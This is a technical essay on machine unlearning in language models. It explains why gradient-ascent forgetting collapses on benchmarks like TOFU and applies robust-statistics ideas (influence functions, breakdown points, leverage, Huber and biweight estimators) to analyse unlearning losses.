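# Bounded influence and breakdown in machine unlearning: why gradient ascent runs away and which weights stop it

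## Forgetting by gradient ascent and how it collapses

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a trained model. Large language models can repeat private details or long stretches of copyrighted text from their training data, and some hold hazardous knowledge about biology or cyberattacks. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also give people a right to have their data deleted. Retraining the model without the data would solve the problem, but a model with billions of parameters takes too much computation to retrain for every request. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less computation, most of which train the finished model a little further. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main families of methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that produces a model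 equivalent to one retrained without the data.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent (GA), which raises the training loss on the unwanted examples. It often destroys the model's other abilities within a few dozen steps.

### The examples, the reference and the loss

The *forget set* contains the examples to remove, and the *retain set* contains the examples on which the model's behavior should not change. The *retrained reference* is a model trained only on the retain set. It is the target for unlearning because it behaves as the original model would have without the forget set. Nobody has this model outside a benchmark, because unlearning is meant to avoid the retraining needed to produce it.

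A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Ordinary training minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 6.9 when $p$ is 0.001.

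GA turns this around. For $n$ question–answer pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in the forget set, it minimises the mean log-probability of the answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Some implementations divide that sum by the answer's length so that long answers do not count for more. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the optimiser can make an answer token improbable by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The optimiser can continue either process indefinitely, since $\log p$ has no lower limit.

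The usual justification for GA is that it undoes training. The original model was trained to minimise the loss on the forget and retain sets together, so raising the loss on the forget set should give something like a model trained only on the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state this rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization* and then show that it can fail badly. Shankar and colleagues reject it outright. They read the literature as showing that GA starts a new path through parameter space instead of retracing the original one, and that it leaves much of the model's internal representation of the material in place.

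An obvious remedy is to add a *retain term*, an ordinary loss on the retain set that holds the model's other behaviour in place. GA with such a term goes by the name of *gradient difference*:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retain loss is the mean of $-\log p$ over retain examples, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the forgetting term. In a common version, $\lambda$ is 1 and the program draws one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set.

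### Imitating the reference or erasing the content

Unlearning papers try either to imitate the retrained reference or to erase the content as fully as possible, whatever the reference would do, and they often don't say which. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call these goals "influence removal" and "full removal". They choose full removal because it simplifies the analysis, and argue that the two usually lead to similar outcomes.

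Erasing an answer and matching a model that never saw it can require different results, however. A model that has never read about a certain author can still guess that a novelist born in Lisbon writes in Portuguese, so it gives the true answer some probability. Training a model to erase the answer pushes that probability far lower. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in a comparison of eight unlearning methods. On its memorisation score, where a higher number means less remaining knowledge, gradient difference reached 0.97 and the retrained reference only 0.31. On its privacy score, which is based on attacks that try to tell whether an example was in the training data, the reference scored 1.00 and gradient difference 0.003. An attacker can recognise the forgotten examples because the model gives their answers unusually low probability. Gradient difference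 therefore does well at removing a weapons recipe, but it is close to the worst option for someone who asked for deletion on privacy grounds.

### TOFU and its measures

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from one benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question–answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, so producing a retrained reference takes only another round of fine-tuning.

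The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10% of the data. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the corresponding sizes as 40, 200 or 400 pairs. The other authors make up the retain set. Two more sets of questions, on real authors and on facts about the world, check for damage to knowledge outside both sets.

*Model utility* summarises how well the model still works on everything except the forget set. Maini and colleagues take three measures on each of the three other sets: the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE-L), and a comparison of right and wrong answers. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low number reduces it sharply. If eight of the numbers were 0.8 and the ninth 0.01, the ordinary average would be 0.71 and the harmonic mean 0.08.

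*Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained reference on the forget set. It is based on the *truth ratio*, which is the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a paraphrase of the right answer. For an invented author who writes historical fiction, one wrong answer is romance. A model that has learned about the author gives the right answer a higher probability, so its truth ratio is low. The benchmark computes the ratio for every forget question with both the unlearned model and the reference, then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

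In the benchmark's calibration figures, Maini and colleagues compared pairs of models that had never seen the forget questions and found p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on those questions. The p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when they compared a model fine-tuned on all the data with a reference model trained without the 10% forget set. The test detects differences in either direction, so a model can fail by remembering too much or by moving too far past the reference.

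A model that emits nonsense may score well on forget quality by accident, because it can give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so match the reference's truth ratios. Maini and colleagues therefore insist on reading forget quality together with model utility. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, add that forget quality is highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers.

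Later papers on TOFU often measure full erasure with *extraction strength*, which was not among the benchmark's original measures. It is based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If the model needs the first $k$ of the answer's $T$ tokens, the extraction strength is $1 - k/T$. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7, and one that produces the whole answer from the question alone scores 1.

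Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, chose extraction strength from five candidates because its scores were the most consistent before and after attacks on the model. Dorna and colleagues also ranked it first among twelve measures, tested on models whose knowledge they had controlled. But it requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes a model that gets only the last token of an answer wrong and scores 0, although it has plainly kept the rest.

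Two other benchmarks recur in this literature. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Papers that use it, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), also check general ability with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. *MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and copyrighted books, and scores the unlearned model on six criteria.

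### The collapse

The TOFU paper reported the first problems with these methods. Maini and colleagues ran GA, gradient difference and two other baselines for five passes over the forget set. With 1% of the data to forget, the models stayed usable but hardly moved towards the reference, and no run on the 2023 model Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality above 0.01. With 5 or 10%, model utility fell steeply. Some models produced gibberish after two passes, even with a retain term in the loss. One began a reply about an invented author's career in good English and then repeated the word "running".

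Zhang and colleagues followed the decline more closely and named it *catastrophic collapse*. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, ran each method for ten passes over the forget set, and averaged the results over five random seeds. In the 1% task, they evaluated the model after every gradient step. Forget quality under both GA and gradient difference peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Each batch held 32 pairs and the forget set only 40, so by the sixth step the model had trained on each pair fewer than five times on average.

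GA and gradient difference did worse on the larger tasks. With 5 or 10% of the data to forget, neither ever reached a forget quality of 0.05, and after a brief rise it fell to a tiny fraction of its peak. Under plain GA in the 5% task, model utility dropped quickly to zero, the model's output probabilities drifted steadily away from the original's, and its answers turned to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ascent first carries the model towards the retrained reference and then past it, with nothing to stop it. This would explain the rise and fall in forget quality, because the test is two-sided.

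The two studies partly disagree about forget quality. Maini and colleagues saw high scores at several late checkpoints in the 5% task, while Zhang and colleagues saw none from GA. Longer training, the use of a chat model, and accidental matches produced by gibberish may each explain part of the difference. Both studies found that model utility falls, so that fall is the safer sign of collapse.

Stopping GA at its best model, such as the one at the sixth step, is difficult in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that practitioners often stop GA early, but that the right moment varies across tasks with no pattern they could discern. That moment is also hard to recognise in a real deployment, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained reference model.

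The models in these experiments are old and the field has moved to other losses, but GA still fails in the same way on newer models. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, ran GA on TOFU with Llama-3 models and saw utility collapse within tens of steps. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports an especially abrupt case on Qwen-7B, in a test with planted secrets. At the smallest dose of GA, the model still revealed about 87% of the secrets. At four times that dose, it answered none of the 360 test questions correctly, and larger doses changed nothing. The gibberish is also the same kind as before. In the samples that *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives as typical of GA, the model repeats a token over and over.

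Collapse is not certain, though, and depends a good deal on the size of the forget set. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) trained small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights. Forgetting 1% of TOFU was fairly easy, but GA and gradient difference both lost utility quickly at 5% and 10%.

Adding a retain term to gradient ascent, as gradient difference does, helps but not reliably. Dorna and colleagues found that gradient difference kept a utility score of 0.79 after 27 tuning trials, compared with 1.00 for the original model. Yin and colleagues used the same method on two Llama-3 models. The one with one billion parameters had a model utility of 0.47, and the one with eight billion collapsed.

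The harm also spreads unevenly. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to the 5% forget set on Llama-2-7B, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about the wider world hardly at all. The GA loss gives every forget example the same nominal weight, whether or not its content overlaps with what the model should keep, and whether the model still knows the answer or lost it many steps ago. Forty such examples were enough to make a seven-billion-parameter model start to decline after six steps. Which of them do the damage, and what limits the damage any one of them can do?

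## Influence, breakdown and leverage in robust statistics

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay close to the right answer when some of the data are wrong. The field took shape in the 1960s, when John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel worked out how far a few bad observations can move an average or a fitted line. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) collected reports on medical, industrial and seismological data and judged that 5 to 10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong because of copying errors, misplaced decimal points or measurements of the wrong thing.

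### M-estimators and the influence function

Many familiar estimates are solutions to a minimisation problem. An *M-estimator* assigns each observation $z_i$ a loss $\rho(z_i, \theta)$ and picks the parameter value with the smallest total:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z_i, \theta)$$

Minimizing the total squared distance to the observations gives the mean, and minimizing the total absolute distance gives the median. The "M" in "M-estimator" stands for maximum likelihood, the special case in which the loss is the negative log-probability of the observation.

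Let $\psi$ be the derivative of $\rho$ with respect to $\theta$. At the minimum of a smooth loss, the derivatives sum to zero, $\sum_i \psi(z_i, \hat\theta) = 0$, so the pulls of the individual observations on the estimate balance.

The *influence function* measures how much one observation shifts that balance. Suppose an observation $z$ receives a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new estimate $\theta_\varepsilon$ then satisfies

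$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \psi(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \left.\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\psi(z, \hat\theta), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \psi(z_i, \hat\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

$H$ is the curvature of the total loss at the minimum. With several parameters, $\psi$ is a vector and $H$ is a matrix, which must be invertible for the formula to work. An observation has a large influence if it pulls hard on the estimate, or if the total loss is so flat that even a weak pull moves the estimate far.

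For the mean, with $\rho = \tfrac12 (x-\theta)^2$, the curvature is $n$ and the influence of an observation $x$ is $(x - \bar x)/n$. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and putting extra weight on the value 500 moves it at a rate of $(500-3)/5 = 99.4$ per unit of weight. Adding 500 as a sixth observation moves the mean by only 82.8, because the influence function is a derivative and is exact only in the limit of small added weight.

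Hampel defined the influence function in terms of a share of the data instead of a unit of weight. This multiplies it by $n$, so the influence on the mean is $x - \bar x$ for any sample size. The rest of this section uses his scaling.

### Gross-error sensitivity and the breakdown point

*Gross-error sensitivity* is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible observations. It is infinite for the mean, because an observation's influence, $x - \bar x$, grows without limit. For the median, *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) derives an influence of $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median $m$. For a standard normal distribution, the magnitude is about 1.25, however far the observation is from the median.

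The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of bad observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state the version for finite samples that David Donoho and Huber introduced in 1983. Replace $k$ of the $n$ observations with any values at all, and find the smallest $k$ for which the estimate $T$ has no limit:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k : \sup |T(\text{altered data}) - T(\text{original data})| = \infty\Big\}$$

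In the example, changing 5 to 500 moves the mean from 3 to 102 and leaves the median at 3. Changing it to 5 million would move the mean past a million, so one bad value in five is enough and the mean's breakdown point is 1/5, or $1/n$ in general. The median survives any two replacements. If 1 and 2 both become enormous, the median of the new data is 5, which is wrong but still within the range of the original numbers. A third replacement can take it anywhere, so its breakdown point is 3/5 here and approaches 1/2 in large samples. (Some texts count the largest harmless number of replacements instead, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median.)

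Davies and Gather prove that no *translation-equivariant* estimator of location has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding 10 to every observation adds 10 to the estimate. If half the sample lies near 1.5 and the other half is an identical copy shifted up by a million, there is no way to tell from the data which half is genuine. The result depends on equivariance, because a useless estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1.

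### Three shapes of ψ

For an estimate of location, the loss depends only on the standardised residual $r = (x-\theta)/s$, the distance from the estimate divided by a measure of spread $s$. A common choice for $s$ is 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which matches the standard deviation when the data are normal. Let $\psi(r)$ be the derivative of $\rho$ with respect to $r$. It has the opposite sign to the derivative with respect to $\theta$, so the influence function is a positive multiple of $\psi(r)$. A graph of $\psi$ therefore shows how much an observation at each distance affects the estimate.

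The mean has $\psi(r) = r$, which grows without limit. Huber's estimator, from 1964, follows the same line up to a constant $k$ and then stays level:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{Huber}}(r) = \begin{cases} r & |r| \le k \\ k\,\mathrm{sign}(r) & |r| > k \end{cases}$$

The pull of an outlier is bounded but persistent, since it has the same strength at ten standard deviations as at a thousand. Tukey's *biweight* returns to zero:

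$$\psi_{\mathrm{biweight}}(r) = \begin{cases} r\left(1 - (r/c)^2\right)^2 & |r| \le c \\ 0 & |r| > c \end{cases}$$

Statisticians call such a function *redescending*. An observation further away than $c$, the *rejection point*, has no effect at all.

Dividing $\psi(r)$ by $r$ gives a weight $w(r)$, and the balance condition becomes $\sum_i w(r_i)(x_i - \theta) = 0$. The estimate is then a weighted mean. Because the weights depend on the estimate, a program computes the two in turn until neither changes, a procedure known as *iteratively reweighted least squares*. The mean gives every observation a weight of 1. Huber's weight is $\min(1, k/|r|)$, and the biweight's is $(1-(r/c)^2)^2$ inside the rejection point and zero outside. With the usual constants, $k = 1.345$ and $c = 4.685$, the pulls and weights are:

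| Residual $r$ | Mean: pull (weight) | Huber: pull (weight) | Biweight: pull (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.91 (0.91) |
| 2 | 2.00 (1.00) | 1.35 (0.67) | 1.34 (0.67) |
| 4 | 4.00 (1.00) | 1.35 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| 10 | 10.00 (1.00) | 1.35 (0.13) | 0 (0) |

The two robust functions hardly differ up to about two standard deviations. Further out, Huber's weight also falls towards zero, but only in inverse proportion to the residual, so the weight times the residual stays constant.

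Both constants give an efficiency of 95% on normal data. *Efficiency* is the smallest achievable variance divided by the estimator's variance, so a 95% efficient estimator needs about 5% more observations to match the precision of the mean. The median's efficiency is 64%. Smaller values of $k$ or $c$ downweight outliers sooner but reduce precision on clean data.

That loss is small compared with what the mean loses on slightly dirty data. Hampel cites a calculation by Tukey in which 10% of the observations come from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, while a mean computed after discarding the top and bottom 6% of the values keeps more than about 95%.

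There is also a theoretical case for Huber's shape. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an unknown symmetric distribution and the rest is normal. Huber showed that his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, provided that $k$ solves

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. Putting $k = 1.345$ into this equation gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.06$, which is within Hampel's range for real data. Huber's estimator is also the most efficient one on normal data for any given limit on gross-error sensitivity.

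In the example with 500 in place of 5, the spread $s$ is 1.48 and Huber's estimate is exactly 3. The value 500 pulls the estimate up with the maximum force, and the value 1, just over the threshold on the other side, cancels this with an equal downward pull. The biweight estimate is 2.5, the mean of the other four values, because 500 gets a weight of zero.

Hampel worked through a less extreme case, a data set that textbooks had used for decades as an example of normally distributed data. It records how much longer ten patients slept with one drug than with another. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, a Huber-type estimate is 1.38 and a redescending estimate is 1.29. Deleting the 4.6 gives a mean of 1.24.

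Redescending functions help most when outliers are far from the rest of the data. In a simulation study at Princeton in 1970–71, Hampel, Tukey, Huber and others compared about 70 estimators on about 20 distributions, mostly with samples of 20. Hampel reports that estimators of Huber's type did well but lost precision unnecessarily when very distant values were possible, because they never reject them completely. Deleting outliers outright worked as well as the redescending estimators when the bad values stood well apart. It did considerably worse when good and bad values overlapped, because a small change in an observation could take its weight from 1 to 0.

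Redescending does not raise the breakdown point. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that any symmetric loss with a bounded, never-decreasing $\psi$ already has a breakdown point of 1/2 for location. The breakdown point is still 1/2 if $\psi$ falls back to zero while $\rho$ keeps growing, as with $\rho = \log(1+r^2)$, but it is typically slightly lower if $\rho$ levels off, as the biweight's does.

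### The starting point of a redescending estimate

A loss with a redescending $\psi$ is not convex. Huber's loss is quadratic near zero and linear beyond, so the total loss is convex and any sensible minimization procedure reaches a minimum from any starting point. The biweight's loss rises and then levels off at $c^2/6$, so a sum of these losses can have a separate local minimum near each cluster of observations, with flat regions in between.

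With biweight weights, the result of iteratively reweighted least squares can depend on the starting point. For the data 1, 2, 3, 4, 500, the procedure converges to 2.5 if it starts at the median, 3, but stays at 500 if it starts there. The total loss is 4.7 at 2.5 and 14.6 at 500. If the procedure starts at the mean, 102, every observation lies beyond the rejection point, so all the weights are zero, the total loss is flat at 18.3, and the procedure cannot move. Huber's weights never reach zero, so with them the procedure returns to 3 from the same start.

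A redescending estimate is therefore no more reliable than its starting value. The standard remedy is to start from an estimate that is already robust, even if imprecise. Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, computed their weights from the residuals of such a first estimate. They showed that the final breakdown point is no lower than that of the first estimate in large samples, and lower by at most $1/n$ in a finite sample.

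### Leverage

In regression, each observation has inputs $x_i$ as well as an outcome $y_i$, and the aim is to find coefficients $\beta$ such that $x_i^\top\beta$ is close to $y_i$. With residuals $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ in units of their spread, an M-estimator solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(r_i)\, x_i = 0$$

The influence of an observation is now proportional to $H^{-1} x\,\psi(r)$. Capping $\psi$ limits the part due to the residual but leaves the factor $x$ unbounded. *Leverage* is the effect an observation can have on the fit because of its inputs, whatever its outcome. Hampel called this "influence of position" and warned that limiting the residuals alone would not be enough.

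Suppose the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) are joined by a bad point at (100, 0), and the spread of the residuals is 1. The four good points lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope 1. When the fitted line must pass through the origin, least squares gives a slope of 0.003, and Huber's estimator does even worse, with a slope of 0.001. Huber's line passes so close to the bad point that the point's residual is only 0.13 and it keeps its full weight of 1, while three of the four good points look like outliers and lose weight.

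The same reasoning gives the breakdown point. Put the bad point at $(X, BX)$, so that a slope of $B$ fits it exactly. Whenever the line misses this point by more than $k$, the point pulls with force $kX$, and the other points together can pull with at most $k\sum|x_i|$. If $X$ is larger than $\sum|x_i|$, the pulls can balance only when the line passes within $k$ of the bad point. Increasing $B$ can then make the fitted slope arbitrarily large, so Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of only $1/n$ here, the same as least squares, compared with 1/2 for location.

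Statisticians measure leverage in least squares by $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where $X$ is now the matrix of all the inputs. $h_i$ is how much the fitted value at point $i$ rises when $y_i$ rises by one unit. Its average is $p/n$ for $p$ coefficients and $n$ points, and Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, treated any point with $h_i$ above twice the average as a leverage point. The bad point in the example has $h = 0.997$.

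Welsch studied a model of house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. For each tract, he measured how many standard errors its fitted value moved when he deleted it, and he regarded anything above 0.43 as notable. The highest score under least squares was 1.66, for a Boston tract with a leverage of 0.295, more than ten times the average. Its residual was just too small to put it on his list of outliers. With Huber's weights, the tract still scored 1.20. Deleting it and four other tracts changed the estimated effect of crime on log prices from −0.012 to −0.019, whereas Huber's method had moved the estimate slightly the other way, to −0.011.

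Two families of weights address the problem by discounting extreme inputs as well as large residuals. Both use a function $w(x)$ that is 1 for ordinary inputs and shrinks for extreme ones:

$$\text{Mallows:}\quad \sum_i w(x_i)\,\psi(r_i)\,x_i = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Schweppe:}\quad \sum_i w(x_i)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{r_i}{w(x_i)}\right) x_i = 0$$

If $w(x)$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/|x|$, the pull of any single point is bounded in both cases. With $w(x) = \min(1, 4/|x|)$, the bad point at $x = 100$ has $w = 0.04$, so its pull is at most $0.04 \times 100 \times 1.345 = 5.4$. Both methods then give a slope of 0.82 instead of 0.001. Some error remains because a bounded influence can still be considerable when there are only five points.

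The two methods differ in how they treat an extreme point that agrees with the rest. Mallows weights multiply its pull by 0.04 even if it lies exactly on the line. This wastes information, because a correct observation far out determines the slope more precisely than many observations close in. In Schweppe's form the factor $w$ cancels for small residuals, so the point keeps its full weight as long as the line passes within $0.04 \times 1.345 = 0.054$ of it. Schweppe and a colleague published the method in 1971 to suppress bad readings when estimating the state of an electric power system.

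Later work looked for the weights that lose the least precision. Krasker (1980), in *Estimation in Linear Regression Models with Disparate Data Points*, proposed an estimator with limited sensitivity to bad data and an efficiency property. Krasker and Welsch (1982) then limited the influence of any small subset of the data and showed that their estimator meets a first-order condition for the best efficiency under that limit. Welsch had tried a simple first step towards such weights on the housing data, discounting a tract only when its leverage and residual together gave it too much influence. The troublesome tract's score fell from 1.20 to 0.13, and the highest score was now 0.75, for a tract that none of his earlier checks had picked out.

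Whether to discount extreme inputs depends on whether they are errors. Hampel gave the example of a series of astronomical observations in which only one dates from antiquity. That observation may be a copying error or the most valuable point in the series, and we cannot tell which from the numbers alone. Huber and the designers of these weights disagreed about what the weights are for. Huber held that bounded-influence regression does not deal with gross errors in the inputs. Krasker and Welsch (1983), in *Comment*, replied that this surprised them, because Huber's own framework was the one that assumed error-free inputs.

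### Small and large contamination

Bounded influence and a high breakdown point are separate properties. Huber compared an estimator to a bridge: the influence function describes the effect of a tiny load, and the breakdown point is the load at which the bridge collapses. The *Short course* reproduces a rule of thumb for simple location estimates from a later textbook by Hampel and colleagues. Extrapolating from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For an estimator that breaks down at 50%, those limits are about 12% and 25% contamination.

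An estimator can have the highest possible breakdown point and still have unbounded influence. Davies and Gather give the example of a least-squares slope cut off at $-n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. No data can push it to infinity, so its breakdown point is 1. Inside those limits it behaves like least squares, so with five observations a single bad one can place the slope anywhere between −5 and 5. The breakdown point measures resistance only to unbounded error, and a bounded error may also ruin the result.

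The opposite combination, bounded influence with a low breakdown point, is a practical problem when there are many inputs. Mallows and Schweppe weights depend on identifying extreme inputs, which requires an estimate of where most inputs lie. Several bad points close together can shift that estimate towards themselves and go undetected, an effect known as *masking*. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, studied how to find the centre of a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. Various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most $1/(d+1)$. The housing model has 13 explanatory variables, which makes this limit about 7%.

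A regression estimator can have a high breakdown point, but a single step cannot combine this with high efficiency. An *S-estimator* chooses the coefficients that minimise a robust measure of the residuals' spread. With the biweight, a constant of $c = 1.547$ gives it a breakdown point of 50% but an efficiency of only 29%. Statisticians therefore work in stages, using an S-estimator to find a safe starting point and a more efficient estimator to refine it. *A Bounded Influence, High Breakdown, Efficient Regression Estimator* (1993) presents an estimator with all three properties and an efficiency above 95% on normal errors.

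The breakdown point is harder to interpret for models that predict categories. Davies and Gather point out that in logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, always setting every coefficient to zero satisfies the natural symmetry requirements and has a breakdown point of 1. The resulting model predicts 50% for every case, so it fails completely as a predictor even though its coefficients never move towards infinity.

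## An unlearning loss read as an estimator

An unlearning run, like an M-estimator, minimises a sum of per-example losses. The influence function therefore applies to unlearning too, and it gives a formula for how far a single forget example moves the finished model. It also shows that the softmax cancels the factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, so the common explanation that this factor makes gradient ascent (GA) run away is wrong.

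### The influence of a forget example

Let $L_r$ be the mean cross-entropy on the retain set and $L_f$ the mean of the forget losses $\ell_i$, one for each forget example. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; L_r(\theta) + \lambda L_f(\theta)$$

Under GA, $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of the answer. The weight $\lambda$ here multiplies the forget loss, so it is the reciprocal of the $\lambda$ in gradient difference, and a larger value puts more weight on forgetting.

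Put a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one forget example, so that the forget loss becomes $L_f + \varepsilon \ell_i$. The same derivation as for any M-estimator then gives

$$\mathrm{IF}_i = -\lambda\,(H_r + \lambda H_f)^{-1} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

where $H_r$ and $H_f$ are the curvature matrices of the two losses. The example's own gradient is only one factor in its influence. The other is the inverse of a curvature that depends on all the examples together.

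GA's forget loss is the negative of cross-entropy, so its curvature is $H_f = -C_f$, where $C_f$ is the usual cross-entropy curvature on the forget set, and the total curvature is $H_r - \lambda C_f$. Convex loss terms ordinarily make the total loss more curved and the estimate harder to move, but under GA the forget examples flatten the total loss. If $\lambda C_f$ cancels $H_r$ in some direction, this matrix is singular and the influence is infinite for any example whose gradient has a component in that direction, however small.

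A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the token to forget, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let the retain term be $\tfrac12(z-4)^2$, which penalizes moving $z$ away from its original value of 4. GA adds $\lambda \log p$. The balance condition is $z - 4 + \lambda(1-p) = 0$, and the total curvature is $1 - \lambda p(1-p)$.

| $\lambda$ | Probability $p$ | Gradient $1-p$ | Curvature | Influence on $z$ |
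|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.78 | −0.29 |
| 20 | 0.963 | 0.037 | 0.29 | −2.6 |
| 21 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.10 | −9.7 |
| 21.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.03 | −32 |

From the top row to the bottom, the gradient less than triples, but the influence grows more than 1,700-fold. The increase in $\lambda$ contributes a factor of 21, and the shrinking curvature contributes a factor of 31. Just before $\lambda$ reaches about 21.11, the model still gives the token a probability of 95%. At that value the curvature reaches zero, this minimum disappears, and the solution jumps to the only one left, near $z = -17$, where the token's probability is about 4 in 100 million. Some minimum always exists here because the retain term is quadratic, but a real retain loss doesn't guarantee one.

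*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) proves a version of this condition for linear regression with squared loss. Gradient difference has a unique minimum if the weight on the retain term is at least $2\Lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_f)/\Lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_r)$, where $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the covariance matrices of the forget and retain inputs, and $\Lambda_{\max}$ and $\Lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Under this condition, the weighted retain loss is more curved in its flattest direction than the forget loss is in its most curved direction.

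### The factor 1/p

Wang and colleagues trace the damage to the gradient of a single token. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

They call $1/p$ the "inverse confidence". When they ran GA on the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, the inverse confidence passed $10^{17}$ at around the 30th step. They conclude that GA concentrates on tokens the model has already forgotten, until the updates overwhelm the parameters. In robust statistics terms, a forgotten token would have unbounded influence, as an outlier does on a mean.

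But $1/p$ multiplies $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which contains a factor of $p$. For the forgotten token $y$ and any other token $v$, the derivatives of the softmax function are

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_y} = p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_y\,p_v$$

Dividing both by $p_y$ gives the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v$$

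At $p_y = 10^{-17}$, the factors $10^{17}$ and $10^{-17}$ multiply to 1. The logit gradient over the whole vocabulary has length at most $\sqrt2$. *CE-U* (2025) gives the same gradient, and Yin and colleagues likewise describe GA's pressure on the token as bounded but not vanishing.

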